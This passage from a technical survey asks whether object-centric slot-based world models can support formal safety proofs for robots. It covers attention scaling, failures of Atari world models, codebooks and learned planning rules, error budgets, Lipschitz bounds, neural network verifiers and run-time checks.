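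Adding objects to a scene can change the predicted effect of a collision in a standard transformer. Suppose disc A is about to hit disc B, and B's slot assigns an attention score of 3 to A and 0 to every other slot, including itself. With four slots, A's attention weight is 0.87. With ten slots, it is 0.69, even if the six new discs are at the far end of the table. Later layers might compensate, but the training loss would not have favored this if every training scene had four discs.

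Switches like those in SPARTAN can avoid this problem if they remove distant objects from the calculation completely. Lei and colleagues' published formula applies the switches when it adds up the contributions, but not when it computes the total they are divided by. If the program does the same, a disc with its switch off can still reduce A's weight. Applying the switches in both places would fix this.

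Lei and colleagues tested SPARTAN with different numbers of objects in CREATE. Each model could first adapt to the new scenes using five recorded trajectories, and SPARTAN then made the smallest errors. This is encouraging, but the scenes also followed changed physical rules, and the adaptation makes it hard to tell how well SPARTAN would have done without new data. They also don't prove that the correct graph can be recovered when the number of objects varies.

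The encoder may handle extra objects better than the dynamics module does. Locatello and colleagues found that Slot Attention could handle extra objects, but they tested it on single images, which did not require it to predict movement.

The number of possible graphs also grows quickly. If each pair of discs either interacts or doesn't, there are 64 graphs for four discs and about 3.5 × 10¹³ for ten. Feng and colleagues solved this problem in planning by restricting the high-level policy to one or two objects at a time. A verifier can't choose which interactions to consider, and can only rule out graphs that are physically impossible, such as one in which a single push makes two distant pairs of discs collide.

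### Objects that vanish in long rollouts

Small errors accumulate when a model feeds its predictions back in as input. If an object has a 0.1 per cent chance of vanishing at each step, it has a 40 per cent chance of vanishing at some point in 512 steps. To keep that chance below 1 per cent, the model would have to lose the object less than once in about 50,000 steps.

Lu, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Weak World Models Behind Strong Agents in Atari Pong*, examined 512-step rollouts from five world models that don't divide the scene into slots. Each model came from an agent that had learned to play Pong by practising inside it. Lu and colleagues froze the models and let a separately trained player control the paddle.

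All five models made obvious mistakes. The ball disappeared in DreamerV3's rollout, and the player's paddle disappeared in DIAMOND's. In other rollouts, the ball reversed direction for no reason or bounced incorrectly off a paddle, or the paddle didn't respond to the player's actions. These mistakes didn't appear when each agent's original policy was in control.

They then trained a new policy entirely within each frozen model and tested it in the real game, where scores range from −21 (the worst possible loss) to 21 (a perfect win).

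| World model | Original agent | New policy trained in the frozen model |
|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | −5.5 | −20.9 |
| DIAMOND | 19.7 | −9.6 |
| TWISTER | 17.7 | −13.3 |
| Simulus | 20.8 | −11.6 |
| STORM | 18.7 | −21.0 |

Each figure comes from a single training run, but the same pattern appeared in other games. Lu and colleagues tested four of the models on 26 Atari games, and the new policies scored lower than the original agents in at least 22 of them.

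One possible explanation is that the original agents never needed a reliable world model. An agent that is still learning keeps correcting its model with new real experience, so the model only has to be accurate near the agent's current behaviour. Lu and colleagues tested this by freezing the models at different stages while the agents went on learning. DreamerV3 and DIAMOND got worse, as expected, but Simulus didn't, so this can't be the whole explanation.

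Training may also give the ball too little weight because it is so small. If the ball covers 4 pixels of a 64 by 64 image, it makes up 0.1 per cent of the picture, and leaving it out adds almost no error. Lu and colleagues therefore used a segmentation program to mark the ball in the training images and added a separate penalty for errors in that area, a method they call Concept-Guided Spatial Regularization.

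When all policies learned from the generated images, the penalty raised DreamerV3's score from −19.2 to −13.4 and DIAMOND's from −9.6 to −1.0. TWISTER and Simulus improved by about 12 points each, while STORM stayed at −21. The ball also behaved more plausibly in the rollouts of DreamerV3, DIAMOND and TWISTER. The approach requires someone to know in advance which object matters. In verification this is often known, because the safety rule usually specifies the object.

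Giving the ball its own slot might make a model less likely to lose it, but these experiments didn't include any slot-based models. Slot-based models that reconstruct pixels also have the same weak training signal for representing a tiny object.

The Pong results also limit what we can conclude from the control results of DLPWM, STICA and similar systems. A high score shows that a world model was good enough to train one policy, often with regular corrections from the real environment. A verifier works with a frozen model, without those corrections, and may have to cover actions that the original policy would never have chosen. Its situation is therefore closer to that of the separately trained player.

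## How are continuous slots turned into a finite model?

Grids work for a few known coordinates but aren't practical for slots, because dividing the range of each of a slot's 128 numbers into ten intervals would give 10¹²⁸ cells for a single object. Researchers can instead train a system to produce the finite description. The system may round each slot to the nearest entry in a learned list of codes, or it may learn true-or-false facts about the scene, such as "A is on B", and rules for how each action changes them.

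### Rounding slots to codes

Vector quantization replaces each new vector with the closest prototype in a codebook, which is a list of prototype vectors learned in training. All vectors closest to the same prototype get the same code, so the codebook divides the space into irregular cells.

*Bootstrapping Top-down Information for Self-modulating Slot Attention* (2024) adds a codebook to Slot Attention, where each prototype represents whole slots. The quantization loss updates only the prototypes, moving them towards the slots, so each prototype approximates the slots it represents.

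A codebook for whole slots also needs a separate entry for every kind of object in every condition. In *Neural Language of Thought Models*, Wu, Lee and Ahn (2024) point out that c colours and s shapes require c × s entries, while separate codebooks for colour and shape require only c + s. With five colours and five shapes, separate codebooks reduce the total from 25 entries to 10. Their model divides each slot into equal blocks and gives each block its own codebook, which all slots share. They report that the blocks come to specialize in properties such as colour, shape and position.

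The table applies this to the four discs, using 50 cells in ten columns and five rows. It also includes two learned codes from earlier sections.

| Code for the scene | Values, counting each variable separately | Joint codes | Variables assigned to objects? |
|---|---|---|---|
| One code for all four discs | 6,250,000 | 6,250,000 | No |
| One code per disc | 200 | 6,250,000 | Yes |
| A column code and a row code per disc | 60 | 6,250,000 | Yes |
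| DreamerV2 | 1,024 | About 1.5 × 10⁴⁸ | No |
| Nishimoto and Matsubara's agent, with four slots | 512 | About 6.3 × 10⁵⁷ | Yes |

If each disc has its own codebook, the total number of entries is the sum of the codebook sizes. Sharing one codebook across the discs reduces the 200 entries to 50, or the 60 to 15, but doesn't change the number of joint codes.

DreamerV2 has 32 variables with 32 values each, which gives 32³² joint codes. Assigning codes to objects doesn't necessarily lower this number, and Nishimoto and Matsubara's agent, which has four slots, has even more. Most of these joint codes probably never occur, but a verifier can leave one out only if it can prove that the code never occurs.

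The code is also only part of DreamerV2's state. In *Mastering Atari with Discrete World Models*, Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2020) combine it with the recurrent vector from which the model predicts the next code, so the same code can lead to different futures depending on what happened before. A finite table of transitions between codes would have to allow for every recurrent vector that could occur with each code.

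Rounding can also hide transitions. Suppose the first cell covers the first 10 cm of the table, and its prototype is a disc at 5 cm. A push of 8 to 12 cm moves that disc to between 13 and 17 cm, always in the second cell. But the same push might leave a disc elsewhere in the first cell still in that cell, or move it to the third. A model that predicted from the prototype alone would miss two of the three possible transitions.

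Rare positions are a further problem. During training, Wu and colleagues reset any code that the model seldom uses, so that the whole codebook stays in use. If discs rarely came near the edge in the training images, the code for that position might disappear, and a disc at the edge would then share a code with discs further in. Their model describes still images, so a world model would also need transitions.

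### Five blocks and thirty facts

Facts about objects can make the transition rules very short. In this example, each of five different blocks is either on a table or on one other block, and no block has more than one block directly on top of it. A tower's position on the table doesn't matter.

Three kinds of fact describe any arrangement. There are 20 possible facts of the form "X is on Y", five of the form "X is on the table" and five of the form "X is clear", meaning that nothing is on top of it. The rule for moving block X from block Y to block Z is:

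- **Preconditions:** X is on Y, X is clear and Z is clear.
- **Effects:** X is on Z and Y is clear. X is no longer on Y, and Z is no longer clear.

A rule like this, with variables, is called a schema. Two more schemas cover moves to and from the table, and all three work for any number of blocks.

| Blocks | Schemas | Possible facts | Specific moves | Combinations of true and false | Legal arrangements |
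|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 12 | 18 | 4,096 | 13 |
| 5 | 3 | 30 | 100 | About 1.07 billion | 501 |
| 10 | 3 | 110 | 900 | About 1.3 × 10³³ | 58,941,091 |

Five blocks can be lined up in 120 ways, and each row can be cut into two towers at any of its four gaps. Halving the result, because the order of the towers doesn't matter, gives 240 legal arrangements. Doing the same for one to five towers gives a total of 120 + 240 + 120 + 20 + 1 = 501.

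Most combinations of facts are impossible. For example, A can't be on B while B is on A. A model checker that starts from a legal arrangement and applies correct rules never reaches an impossible one, so with five blocks it visits at most 501 states instead of a billion. But the number of legal arrangements still multiplies as blocks are added, and going from five blocks to ten increases it by a factor of about 118,000.

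If the blocks are interchangeable, only the heights of the towers matter, and the number of arrangements falls to 7 for five blocks and 42 for ten.

### Learning the facts from images

An early system for learning such facts came from Asai (2019), in *Unsupervised Grounding of Plannable First-Order Logic Representation from Images*. It doesn't find the objects itself. Another program has to supply a list of objects, each with its features, such as its pixels and position. The system then repeats the following steps in several parallel units:

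1. An attention network selects a fixed number of objects, usually two. It makes a definite choice instead of blending several objects together.
2. A set of small networks, the predicates, each return true or false for the selected objects. All units use the same predicates.
3. A decoder tries to reconstruct all the objects from the combined true-or-false values.

The decoder receives only the predicates, so they have to capture useful information. Asai tested this on the 8-puzzle, where eight numbered tiles slide around a three-by-three frame. One learned predicate appeared to mean that both selected tiles were in the bottom row, with the first to the left of the second. Nobody had given the system this relation, and a person had to work out its meaning from examples.

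Sharing predicates made the network smaller, but it didn't shorten the description of a state. With predicates about pairs, the smallest successful network had about 268,000 weights and used 54 true-or-false values. An older system that encoded the whole puzzle without relations needed 3.4 million weights but only 18 values.

The system didn't learn schemas either. For planning, Asai used a program that turned every transition in the environment into a separate action. A blocks world with five blocks, three fixed stacks and two possible surface finishes for each block has 80,640 states and 518,400 transitions. Preparing the resulting model for the planner took more than 128 gigabytes of memory, so Asai ran the main planning tests with three blocks.

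Occhipinti, Bonet and Geffner (2022), in *Learning First-Order Symbolic Planning Representations That Are Grounded*, do learn schemas with variables. Their method starts from images already converted into objects and relations such as "left" and "above", so it also depends on a separate program to find the objects.

### Learning rules without objects

Ajith and Chamzas (2026), in *STRIPS-WM*, learn facts and rules without using objects at all. Each training example consists of an image, the number of an action and the image that followed. Action 12 might mean "pick up the mug from place 3", but the system receives only the number. It learns rules in the style of STRIPS, a classical planning language in which actions have preconditions and effects, in three stages:

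1. An encoder compresses each image to between five and seven numbers and rounds each to one of five levels. Images with the same code count as one state, and the recorded actions link these states into a graph.
2. A constraint solver describes each state with a fixed number of true-or-false facts and gives each action its preconditions and effects. The rules must permit every recorded action and should reproduce its result.
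3. A classifier learns to recognize these facts in new images, so that a planner can search for a route from a start image to a goal image.

Ajith and Chamzas tried different numbers of facts and kept the smallest number that gave a compact set of rules within the solver's time limit. They used nine for a world of three identical blocks and 35 for arranging five objects on a dinner table. Those 35 facts can combine in about 34 billion ways, and nothing ties a fact to a particular object. Adding a sixth object would require new training data.

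The solver can also correct some of the encoder's mistakes. On real photographs of the dinner table, the encoder split 71 true states into 111 because it gave different codes to some images of the same arrangement. The solver merged the 111 states back into 71.

Recorded actions alone don't reveal preconditions, because a rule with no preconditions would permit every recorded action. The solver therefore treats an action as impossible in any state where the data contains no example of it, and each exception adds a penalty. When Ajith and Chamzas removed this assumption, the solver gave the dinner-table states only two different descriptions, and planning never succeeded.

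This assumption helps planning but is dangerous for verification, because it tends to exclude possible transitions that nobody has recorded. The simulated dinner table had seven places for its five objects. If each place holds at most one object and the robot can hold one, there are 6,720 possible states, but the training data covered only 101.

In one case, the shortest plan in the learned graph took 20 actions, although four would have been enough, because the shorter route passed through an arrangement missing from the data. A model checker searching the same graph would also miss that arrangement, even if it were dangerous.

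### Learning rules about named objects

*From Pixels to Predicates* (Athalye, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) starts with objects that a person has named and described, for example as a "blue mop". People also supply the robot's skills, such as grasping and wiping, and the facts needed to state a goal. The system learns the remaining facts and the rules from a few demonstrations.

A vision-language model generates statements that might matter in each demonstration, such as "there is nothing on the coffee table". Replacing the coffee table with a variable turns this statement into a predicate that applies to any table. The same model then labels each statement as true or false for each image.

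This often produces more than 100 predicates, many of them redundant. A search adds them one at a time, always choosing the one that most improves a score for how well the resulting rules support planning. It stops when the improvement becomes too small. Using all the proposed predicates made the rules overfit the demonstrations, and planning failed completely.

To learn a rule, the system groups the recorded steps in which the same skill changed the same facts. It replaces the objects with variables and turns the facts that were true beforehand into preconditions. The vision-language model sometimes makes mistakes, so in simulation a fact only had to be true in 80 per cent of a group's steps to become a precondition. The system also deleted any rule that covered less than 5 per cent of a skill's recorded uses.

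Both measures can remove real behaviour from the model. If a fact was true in nine of ten steps, it becomes a precondition, and the rule then excludes the tenth step even if it really happened. If a cup slipped out of the robot's hand in three of 100 attempts, the system would delete the rule for slipping. The demonstrations contain only successful actions, so failures like this would normally be missing anyway.

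Unlike STRIPS-WM's rules, these have variables and can apply to more objects than the demonstrations contained. In one simulated task, 11 of the 12 demonstrations showed one burger being made and the other showed two, while the test tasks required five or six.

### Tested by planning

Researchers mainly test these models by giving a planner a set of problems and counting how many it solves.

| System | Where the objects come from | Problems | Success |
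|---|---|---|---|
| Asai | Supplied as features | 8-puzzle | 40 of 40 |
| Asai | Supplied as features | Three blocks | 30 of 30 |
| Ajith and Chamzas | None used | Three blocks | 100% |
| Ajith and Chamzas | None used | Dinner table, real images | 100% |
| Ajith and Chamzas | None used | Dinner table, simulated images | Lower for longer plans |
| Athalye and colleagues | Named by a person | Cleaning a table | 15 of 15 |
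| Athalye and colleagues | Named by a person | Operating a juicer | 10 of 15 |

The results aren't directly comparable. Ajith and Chamzas used 200 pairs of start and goal images for each plan length and checked the plans in a hand-built graph of the environment. Athalye and colleagues counted a real-world test as a success if the system produced a correct plan. A vision-language model that planned directly, without learned rules, succeeded in 11 of the 15 cleaning tests and 5 of the 15 juicer tests. The rule-based system failed in these tests only because its vision-language model misjudged a fact.

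Success rates were lower for executing the dinner-table plans with a simulated robot arm than for finding them, especially when the plans were long. The robot sometimes left an object between two places, which put the scene in a state that the finite model didn't contain, and the system could not recover.

A model can also match all its training data and still be wrong. In the simulated dinner-table task, the learned rules reproduced every recorded transition exactly, yet some longer plans failed. Ajith and Chamzas prove that their solver's rules fit the learned graph to the extent that the penalties allow, but note that this doesn't guarantee success in the environment.

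Asai calls the learned representation "sound for planning" because the planner solved every puzzle. Verification requires a different kind of soundness, because a safety proof has to cover every route that could lead to harm, whereas a planner needs to find only one that works. Suppose a finite model of the four discs left out every transition in which a disc falls off the table. Plans for moving discs around the middle would still work, but a model checker would wrongly report that no disc can fall.

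Testing more plans would not solve this, because the results apply only to the plans the planner chooses, which may never involve the missing transitions.

In a very small world, a verifier could compare the learned model with reality for every action in every state. The world of three identical blocks has 16 states and 18 actions, so there are only 288 combinations to check. But the comparison requires a complete and correct list of what each action does in each state, and a verifier with that list could check the safety rule on it directly.

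## Can a safety proof rest on learned slots?

A safety proof for a robot with a slot-based world model has to establish that a finite model satisfies the safety rule, that the finite model is a sound abstraction of the neural model, and that the neural model matches the world. Two arXiv searches on 4 December 2026 found no formal verification of a slot-based world model. The searches didn't cover the wider web, so such a proof may exist elsewhere.

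### Which errors break which claim

A model checker can show that the finite model satisfies the rule without using any images, so errors in the slots affect only the other two claims.

To be sound, the finite model must have a counterpart for every state and step of the neural model. Sun, Khedr and Shoukry (2018), in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controlled Autonomous Systems*, call this a simulation relation. For the proof to hold in the real world, the slots must also describe the real scene, and the neural model must allow for the scene that follows.

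| Error | Is the abstraction still sound? | Does the model still match the world? |
|---|---|---|
| The encoder misses disc C | Yes, since both models lack C | No |
| One slot holds A and B | Not if the verifier gives that slot only one disc's 50 cells | Only if the slot determines both positions |
| Two slots hold half of C each | Not if the verifier ignores the link between the halves | Only if the predicted halves stay together |
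| The slots for A and B swap | Not if the finite model leaves out the jump | Not for a rule about A, but yes for identical discs and a rule that treats them alike |
| B's slot also stores A's position | Not if the verifier removes A from B's parents | Yes, if the predictions remain correct |

A missed object is especially dangerous because the plan can still pass the check. Yu points out that a plan with no violations in the model may still be unsafe if the model omits the relevant event. If disc C is missing from the model, a checker can correctly prove that no disc in the model falls, while the arm pushes the real C off the table.

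### An error budget

Suppose an encoder misses each object in 0.1 per cent of frames. With five objects and 1,000 frames, or about 33 seconds of video, it has 5,000 opportunities to miss one. If the errors are independent, the probability that it never does is

0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0067,

so only about 0.7 per cent of runs have no miss. To raise that to 99 per cent, the miss rate would have to fall to about 2 in a million. Confirming such a rate with 95 per cent confidence would take about 1.5 million independent views of an object without a single miss.

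One missed frame may do no harm if the system stores the object's last position. Suppose it can fill gaps of up to two frames, so that only three misses in a row matter. If errors are independent, this happens in about 5 runs in a million.

But misses may come in clusters. Suppose the average rate is still 0.1 per cent, but each miss has a 90 per cent chance of continuing into the next frame. About 60 per cent of runs then have no misses, far better than 0.7 per cent, though about a third now contain a gap of three frames or more.

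Misses that cluster at moments of contact are worse still, because that is when one disc may knock another off the table. If the discs touch in 1 per cent of frames and all the misses occur then, an overall miss rate of 0.1 per cent becomes 10 per cent during contact. If the encoder always loses both discs together, both are missing in 0.1 per cent of frames, compared with 0.0001 per cent if the errors were independent.

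The average miss rate also depends on the controller. A new controller that brings discs into contact in 20 per cent of frames would raise it from 0.1 to 2 per cent, with no change to the encoder. Ferraro and colleagues saw one model's particles shift around contact, but their results don't show whether errors in different slots occur together.

A verifier can avoid assuming that errors are independent by adding up their probabilities, as it can when a safety rule is split into rules about single discs. If the chance of a miss is 2 in a million at each of the 5,000 opportunities, the chance of at least one miss is at most 1 per cent, however the errors cluster. If the chance is 0.1 per cent at each opportunity, the sum is 5, which is useless as a limit because a probability can't exceed 1.

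### Are slot models smooth enough?

Dividing slot values into cells adds a further error. Soudjani and colleagues derived a bound on this kind of error for dynamic Bayesian networks, but it would apply here only if the noise were independent and the Lipschitz constant of every link were known.

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) prove in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that standard attention has no Lipschitz constant if its inputs can be arbitrarily large. For example, suppose two slots contain the single numbers 0 and t, and attention uses these numbers directly as queries, keys and values. The slot containing 0 gives both slots a score of 0, so its output is their average, t/2. A small increase in its content raises its score for the other slot, and its output changes at a rate of ½ + t²/4, which is 25.5 for t = 10 and 2,500.5 for t = 100. The paper also proposes a distance-based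 attention formula that does have a Lipschitz constant.

Limiting the size of the inputs also solves the problem. *How Smooth Is Attention?* (2023) gives a finite bound for masked self-attention, where each input attends only to itself and earlier inputs. *A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks* (2026) does the same for cross-attention with a fixed number of inputs. Slots collect image features much as cross-attention does, but Slot Attention normalizes its weights differently, so someone would have to adapt the proof.

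A finite constant can become useless when Slot Attention is applied repeatedly. If one pass can enlarge a difference fivefold, three passes can enlarge it 125 times. Over ten frames, with three passes per frame and each frame starting from the previous frame's slots, the factor can reach 5³⁰, or about 10²¹. *How to build and train your recurrent-depth model* (2026) derives bounds for attention in networks that apply the same layers repeatedly. One bound contains the factor 1 + 2Be⁴ᴮ, where B is one of the theorem's constants. Raising B from 1 to 2 raises this factor from about 110 to nearly 12,000.

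The differences would not accumulate without limit if each pass were a contraction, meaning that it brings any two states closer together by at least a fixed factor. *Smoothing Slot Attention Iterations and Recurrences* (2025) treats the update as a contraction with a constant α below 1. Under that assumption, the effects of all the passes add up to at most 1/(1 − α) times the effect of one.

The slot update can't be a contraction over all possible slots if the model separates objects. Slot Attention treats its slots alike, so swapping two slots before a pass has the same effect as swapping them afterwards. If every pass brought the original and swapped states closer together, it would also make the two slots more similar, and eventually all the slots would be the same. But separating objects requires small initial differences to grow. The update might still be a contraction once each slot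 has settled on its object, but a verifier would then have to prove that the slots stay in that region.

There is also some evidence against relying on extra passes to settle the slots. *Spotlight Attention* (2023) reports that standard Slot Attention performs worse as the number of passes increases, while a version that encourages each slot to cover one compact area isn't systematically affected.

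Even moderate constants would make the calculation enormous. Four slots of 128 numbers each give 512 variables, and attention can link each variable to all 512, for a total of 262,144 links. The eight-variable chain of Soudjani and colleagues had 15 links and needed about 18,000 intervals per variable. If the slot variables' links were as strong as the chain's, the same error limit would require about 317 million intervals per variable. If they were a hundred times weaker, it would still require about 3 million.

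### Is the noise independent?

Many slot models predict a single next state without noise, which makes the bound infinite. When a model does have randomness, competition between slots can spread it from one slot to another. Slot Attention starts from random slots, as *Shepherding Slots to Objects* (2023) describes, so an unlucky draw for A's slot can also change which image features B's slot receives.

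Soudjani and colleagues allow noise to be dependent within a group of variables, as long as the groups are independent of each other. If all the slots compete, there may be only one group, containing the whole scene, and the factored description would lose its advantage.

For linear systems with Gaussian noise, they also mention changing coordinates to make the noise independent. If the errors in two discs' positions are equally large and correlated, the new coordinates are the sum and difference of the positions. This is the mixed code that gives each variable two parents, so the verifier would gain independent noise but could lose sparse dependence.

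### What verifiers can do with attention

A verifier can compute bounds on a network's outputs for a particular set of inputs, instead of relying on one Lipschitz constant for the whole network. It starts with a range for each input and computes the resulting ranges layer by layer. Softmax, which turns attention scores into weights, is hard to bound this way because every weight depends on all the scores.

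*Vertex-Softmax* (Rezazadeh and Davoodi, 2026) solves one part of this problem exactly. Suppose three slots would move disc B by 10, 4 and 0 cm, and its predicted movement is the attention-weighted average of these distances. Each attention score can be anywhere from 0 to 1. Bounding each weight separately gives a maximum movement of 8.07 cm, which is too high because the first two slots' weights can't both be at their maximum at once.

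Rezazadeh and Davoodi prove that the true maximum occurs when each score is at one end of its range. It's also enough to sort the slots by their effect and check the cases where the scores are 1 for the top 0, 1, ..., K slots and 0 for the rest. For three slots, these four cases give 4.67, 6.61, 5.91 and 4.67 cm, so the maximum is 6.61 cm. With K slots, there are K + 1 cases to check instead of 2ᴷ.

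Rezazadeh and Davoodi tested the method on image classifiers by checking whether any small change to the pixels could alter the answer. For a model with 49 image patches that distinguishes the digits 0 and 1, the share of correctly classified images they could certify rose from 46.5 to 92.5 per cent. With all ten digits, 16 patches and the same limit on pixel changes, it rose only from 0.1 to 1.2 per cent. They used models with a single attention block and note that they did not test deep transformers with layer normalization.

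Their result is exact only if the scores can vary independently. In a real network, A's position may affect several scores at once, so some combinations the verifier allows may never occur. A verifier loses information in the same way when it keeps separate records for discs that have touched.

*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (2024) tightens the limits by splitting the range of a value inside the network into smaller ranges and checking each one. The tests included vision transformers and long short-term memory networks (LSTMs), whose recurrent gates resemble those in Slot Attention. The results table leaves out cases where an attack had already found a counterexample and, for all but the first network, cases that a simpler verifier could solve.

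| Network | Cases proved |
|---|---|
| LSTM, 32 hidden units, 7 steps, digits | 84 of 98 |
| LSTM, 32 hidden units, 4 steps, colour photographs | 20 of 100 |
| LSTM, 64 hidden units, 4 steps, colour photographs | 14 of 100 |
| Vision transformer, 1 layer, 3 heads | 49 of 67 |
| Vision transformer, 2 layers, 6 heads | 56 of 69 |

The two vision transformers in the 2025 neural-network verification competition were of a similar scale, with two or three layers, three attention heads and between 68,000 and 76,000 weights (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). Their designers made them shallow and narrow, and replaced layer normalization, to make verification easier. Another network in the competition had 138 million weights but no attention, so size isn't the only difficulty.

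These tests cover only tiny changes around a single image. In both sets of vision transformer tests, each colour value could change by at most 1/255 of its full range. When a disc moves by a centimetre, pixels at its edge can change from the table's colour to the disc's. A proof for all positions in a 10 cm cell would therefore have to cover much larger changes, and a proof about a video would have to cover them over many steps.

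Verifiers also make mistakes. When the competition's organizers required counterexamples to work exactly, they recorded 55 incorrect or unsupported results for one tool, five for another and two for a third. Some counterexamples worked on one computer but not on another because of rounding. A tool can make its results easier to trust by producing a proof that a separate program checks. The verifier *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) can do this for some types of problem.

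### Proofs with objects supplied by hand

Verification has gone further when people supply the objects and their variables. Sun and colleagues studied a robot that measures distances with laser beams and steers with a neural network. They assumed that the obstacles' shapes and positions were known and that the robot always faced the same way. This let them divide the floor into regions where the laser readings are a linear function of the robot's position, and include the sensor in the proof.

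The number of regions grows exponentially with the number of lasers and obstacle corners, so Sun and colleagues first group the regions using only a few lasers. If a solver shows that the robot can't move from a region to a whole group, the verifier removes all those transitions at once. Otherwise it checks each region in the group separately.

Another approach, predicate abstraction, describes states by the facts that matter for the proof. Each abstract state is a combination of true and false answers to questions such as "is x greater than 80?". Vinzent and Hoffmann (2021), in *Neural Network Action Policy Verification via Predicate Abstraction*, apply this to neural networks that choose actions. Their state variables are integers with a limited range, and the rules for each action are linear. In a later paper with the same title, Vinzent, Steinmetz and Hoffmann note that such proofs face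 both state explosion and the difficulty of analysing even one decision by the network.

Suppose disc A starts 78 cm from the left edge of the table, and each push moves it 12 cm. The network pushes it right to 90 cm, then left back to 78 cm, and repeats. If the disc were at 95 cm, the network would push it right and over the edge. A verifier that records only whether the disc is beyond 80 cm treats 90 and 95 cm as the same state, so it reports that the disc could fall, even though the disc never reaches 95 cm.

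*Neural Policy Safety Verification via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Sharma and Hoffmann, 2023) presents a method that corrects such false alarms automatically. The method checks whether the network would choose each action on the route. If it wouldn't, the method adds a new question, such as "is x greater than 92?", and tries again. In experiments that included a comparison with a leading model checker, only this method proved any policies safe. *Probabilistic Safety Verification of Neural Policies via Predicate Abstraction* (Vinzent, Hermanns and Hoffmann) extends it to actions with random outcomes.

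The test problems came from research on automated planning. *A Review of Validation and Verification of Neural Network-based Policies* (2023) reports that the 2022 version of the method worked on more of them than listing every state did. The review adds that the method needs a formal model of the problem and full access to the network, and that most of its optimizations work only for rectified linear units, a simple type of network unit. A learned slot model would not provide integer variables or linear rules.

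Graph networks, which some slot models use to predict movement, can sometimes be verified too. Wu, Isac and colleagues describe how researchers used Marabou to check Decima, a graph network that schedules computing jobs. The property was that users can't get a job scheduled earlier by misstating the resources it needs. It held for the vast majority of the job profiles they examined and failed for some. Here too, the network received a correct list of objects, the jobs.

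Proofs that cover a whole state space are still limited to small systems. In one benchmark from the 2025 competition, verifiers check neural safety certificates for nine control tasks over every state within given limits. The tasks have two to six state variables, and the networks have 1,000 to 4,000 weights. The positions of four discs alone require eight variables, more than any of these tasks has.

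### Can unsupervised slots ever carry a guarantee?

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* makes a world model one of the three components of a quantitative guarantee. Delgrange argues that agents should build models suitable for formal analysis from the start, instead of adding safety checks afterwards. In each learning cycle, the agent would improve its predictive model, strengthen a symbolic abstraction of that model and test it against a formal specification. Verification would continue after training to keep the model and the real environment in agreement.

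There is a strong case for representing objects separately in the model. A rule about disc A needs a variable that describes disc A, and sparse dependence or symmetry can reduce the work of verification only if objects are separate. But this doesn't settle whether a network can be trusted to find those objects without labels.

There is good reason to doubt that a safety proof can rest on learned slots, since the training loss never directly penalizes a missed or merged object. Locatello and colleagues suggest checking the attention masks for signs that the slots have specialized in the wrong way. This may reveal a fault, but it can't rule out faults in unexamined images.

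A proof that a slot gives A's position to within 1 cm in every possible image would hold however the network was trained, even without labels. But the proof would need a description of every possible image. The program that draws the images provides one for a simulated table. Describing every image from a real camera is harder, because the description would have to cover lighting, dirt, reflections and unfamiliar objects.

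Measured accuracy is not a proof, either for unsupervised slots or for a detector trained with labels. Unsupervised slots are a weaker basis for a guarantee because their errors are harder to control and measure. For now, the realistic aim is a guarantee that holds if perception errors stay within a stated limit, together with separate evidence that they do.

### Detectors, run-time checks and statistical bounds

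Supervised detectors are the most direct improvement, because training with labels penalizes a missed disc and can fix which output describes which type of object. In tests by Rubinstein and colleagues, segmentation programs trained on marked outlines separated objects better than slot models did. But those tests measured average overlap, so they don't show whether any program comes close to 2 misses in a million.

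Checks during operation can catch some of the remaining errors. In the table example, the robot could stop if the encoder found fewer than four discs, if the centres of two 6 cm wide discs appeared less than 6 cm apart, or if a disc appeared far from its predicted position. These checks could detect many missed, merged or split objects. They would probably not detect that two nearby discs had swapped slots, or that B's slot also contained A's position.

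If such checks catch 99 per cent of the misses in the earlier example and the errors are independent, the share of runs without an undetected miss rises from 0.7 per cent to about 95 per cent. But if the checks also wrongly stop the robot in 0.1 per cent of frames, these false alarms interrupt about 63 per cent of runs.

Stopping must also be safe. The discs on the table can stop safely because they come to rest when the push ends, but a car on a motorway needs a different fallback. *Rethinking World Models for Safety-Critical Embodied Systems* (2026) proposes that the world model send its predictions and uncertainties to a separate safety filter, which accepts, changes or rejects each action. Before relying on these predictions, the system would check that its observations are recent, that the model applies to the situation and that a backup action is available. The guarantee still depends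 on assumptions about state estimation. If the filter gets its positions from the same slots as the world model, it cannot account for a disc that those slots omit.

Statistical methods can estimate how often errors still occur after training and checks. *SENTINEL* (2025) tests sampled runs of robot agents against formal safety rules, and acknowledges that this doesn't give a formal guarantee. If 3,000 independent runs contain no failure, the failure rate is below 0.1 per cent with 95 per cent confidence. Showing with the same confidence that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million runs without a failure.

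Conformal prediction uses recorded errors to set a limit on the errors in the next run. NNV, one of the tools that Kaulen and colleagues describe, uses it for networks too large for its exact methods, and provides only probabilistic guarantees for them. For the discs, a developer could record the largest position error in each of 99 complete runs and sort the results. If the 95th smallest is 1.2 cm, the errors in the next run will stay within 1.2 cm with a probability of at least 95 per cent, averaged over possible sets of recorded runs. A verifier could then add 1.2 cm to the radius of every disc and prove the safety rule for the enlarged discs.

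This method works even if errors cluster at contact, because it uses the worst error in each run instead of treating frames as independent. But it would fail with the encoder from the error budget. A missed disc has no position, so its error counts as infinite, and if misses were independent, more than 99 per cent of runs would contain at least one miss. The recorded runs must also come from the same conditions as the next run. If the controller changes, the developer has to record new runs, because the new controller may push the discs together more often.
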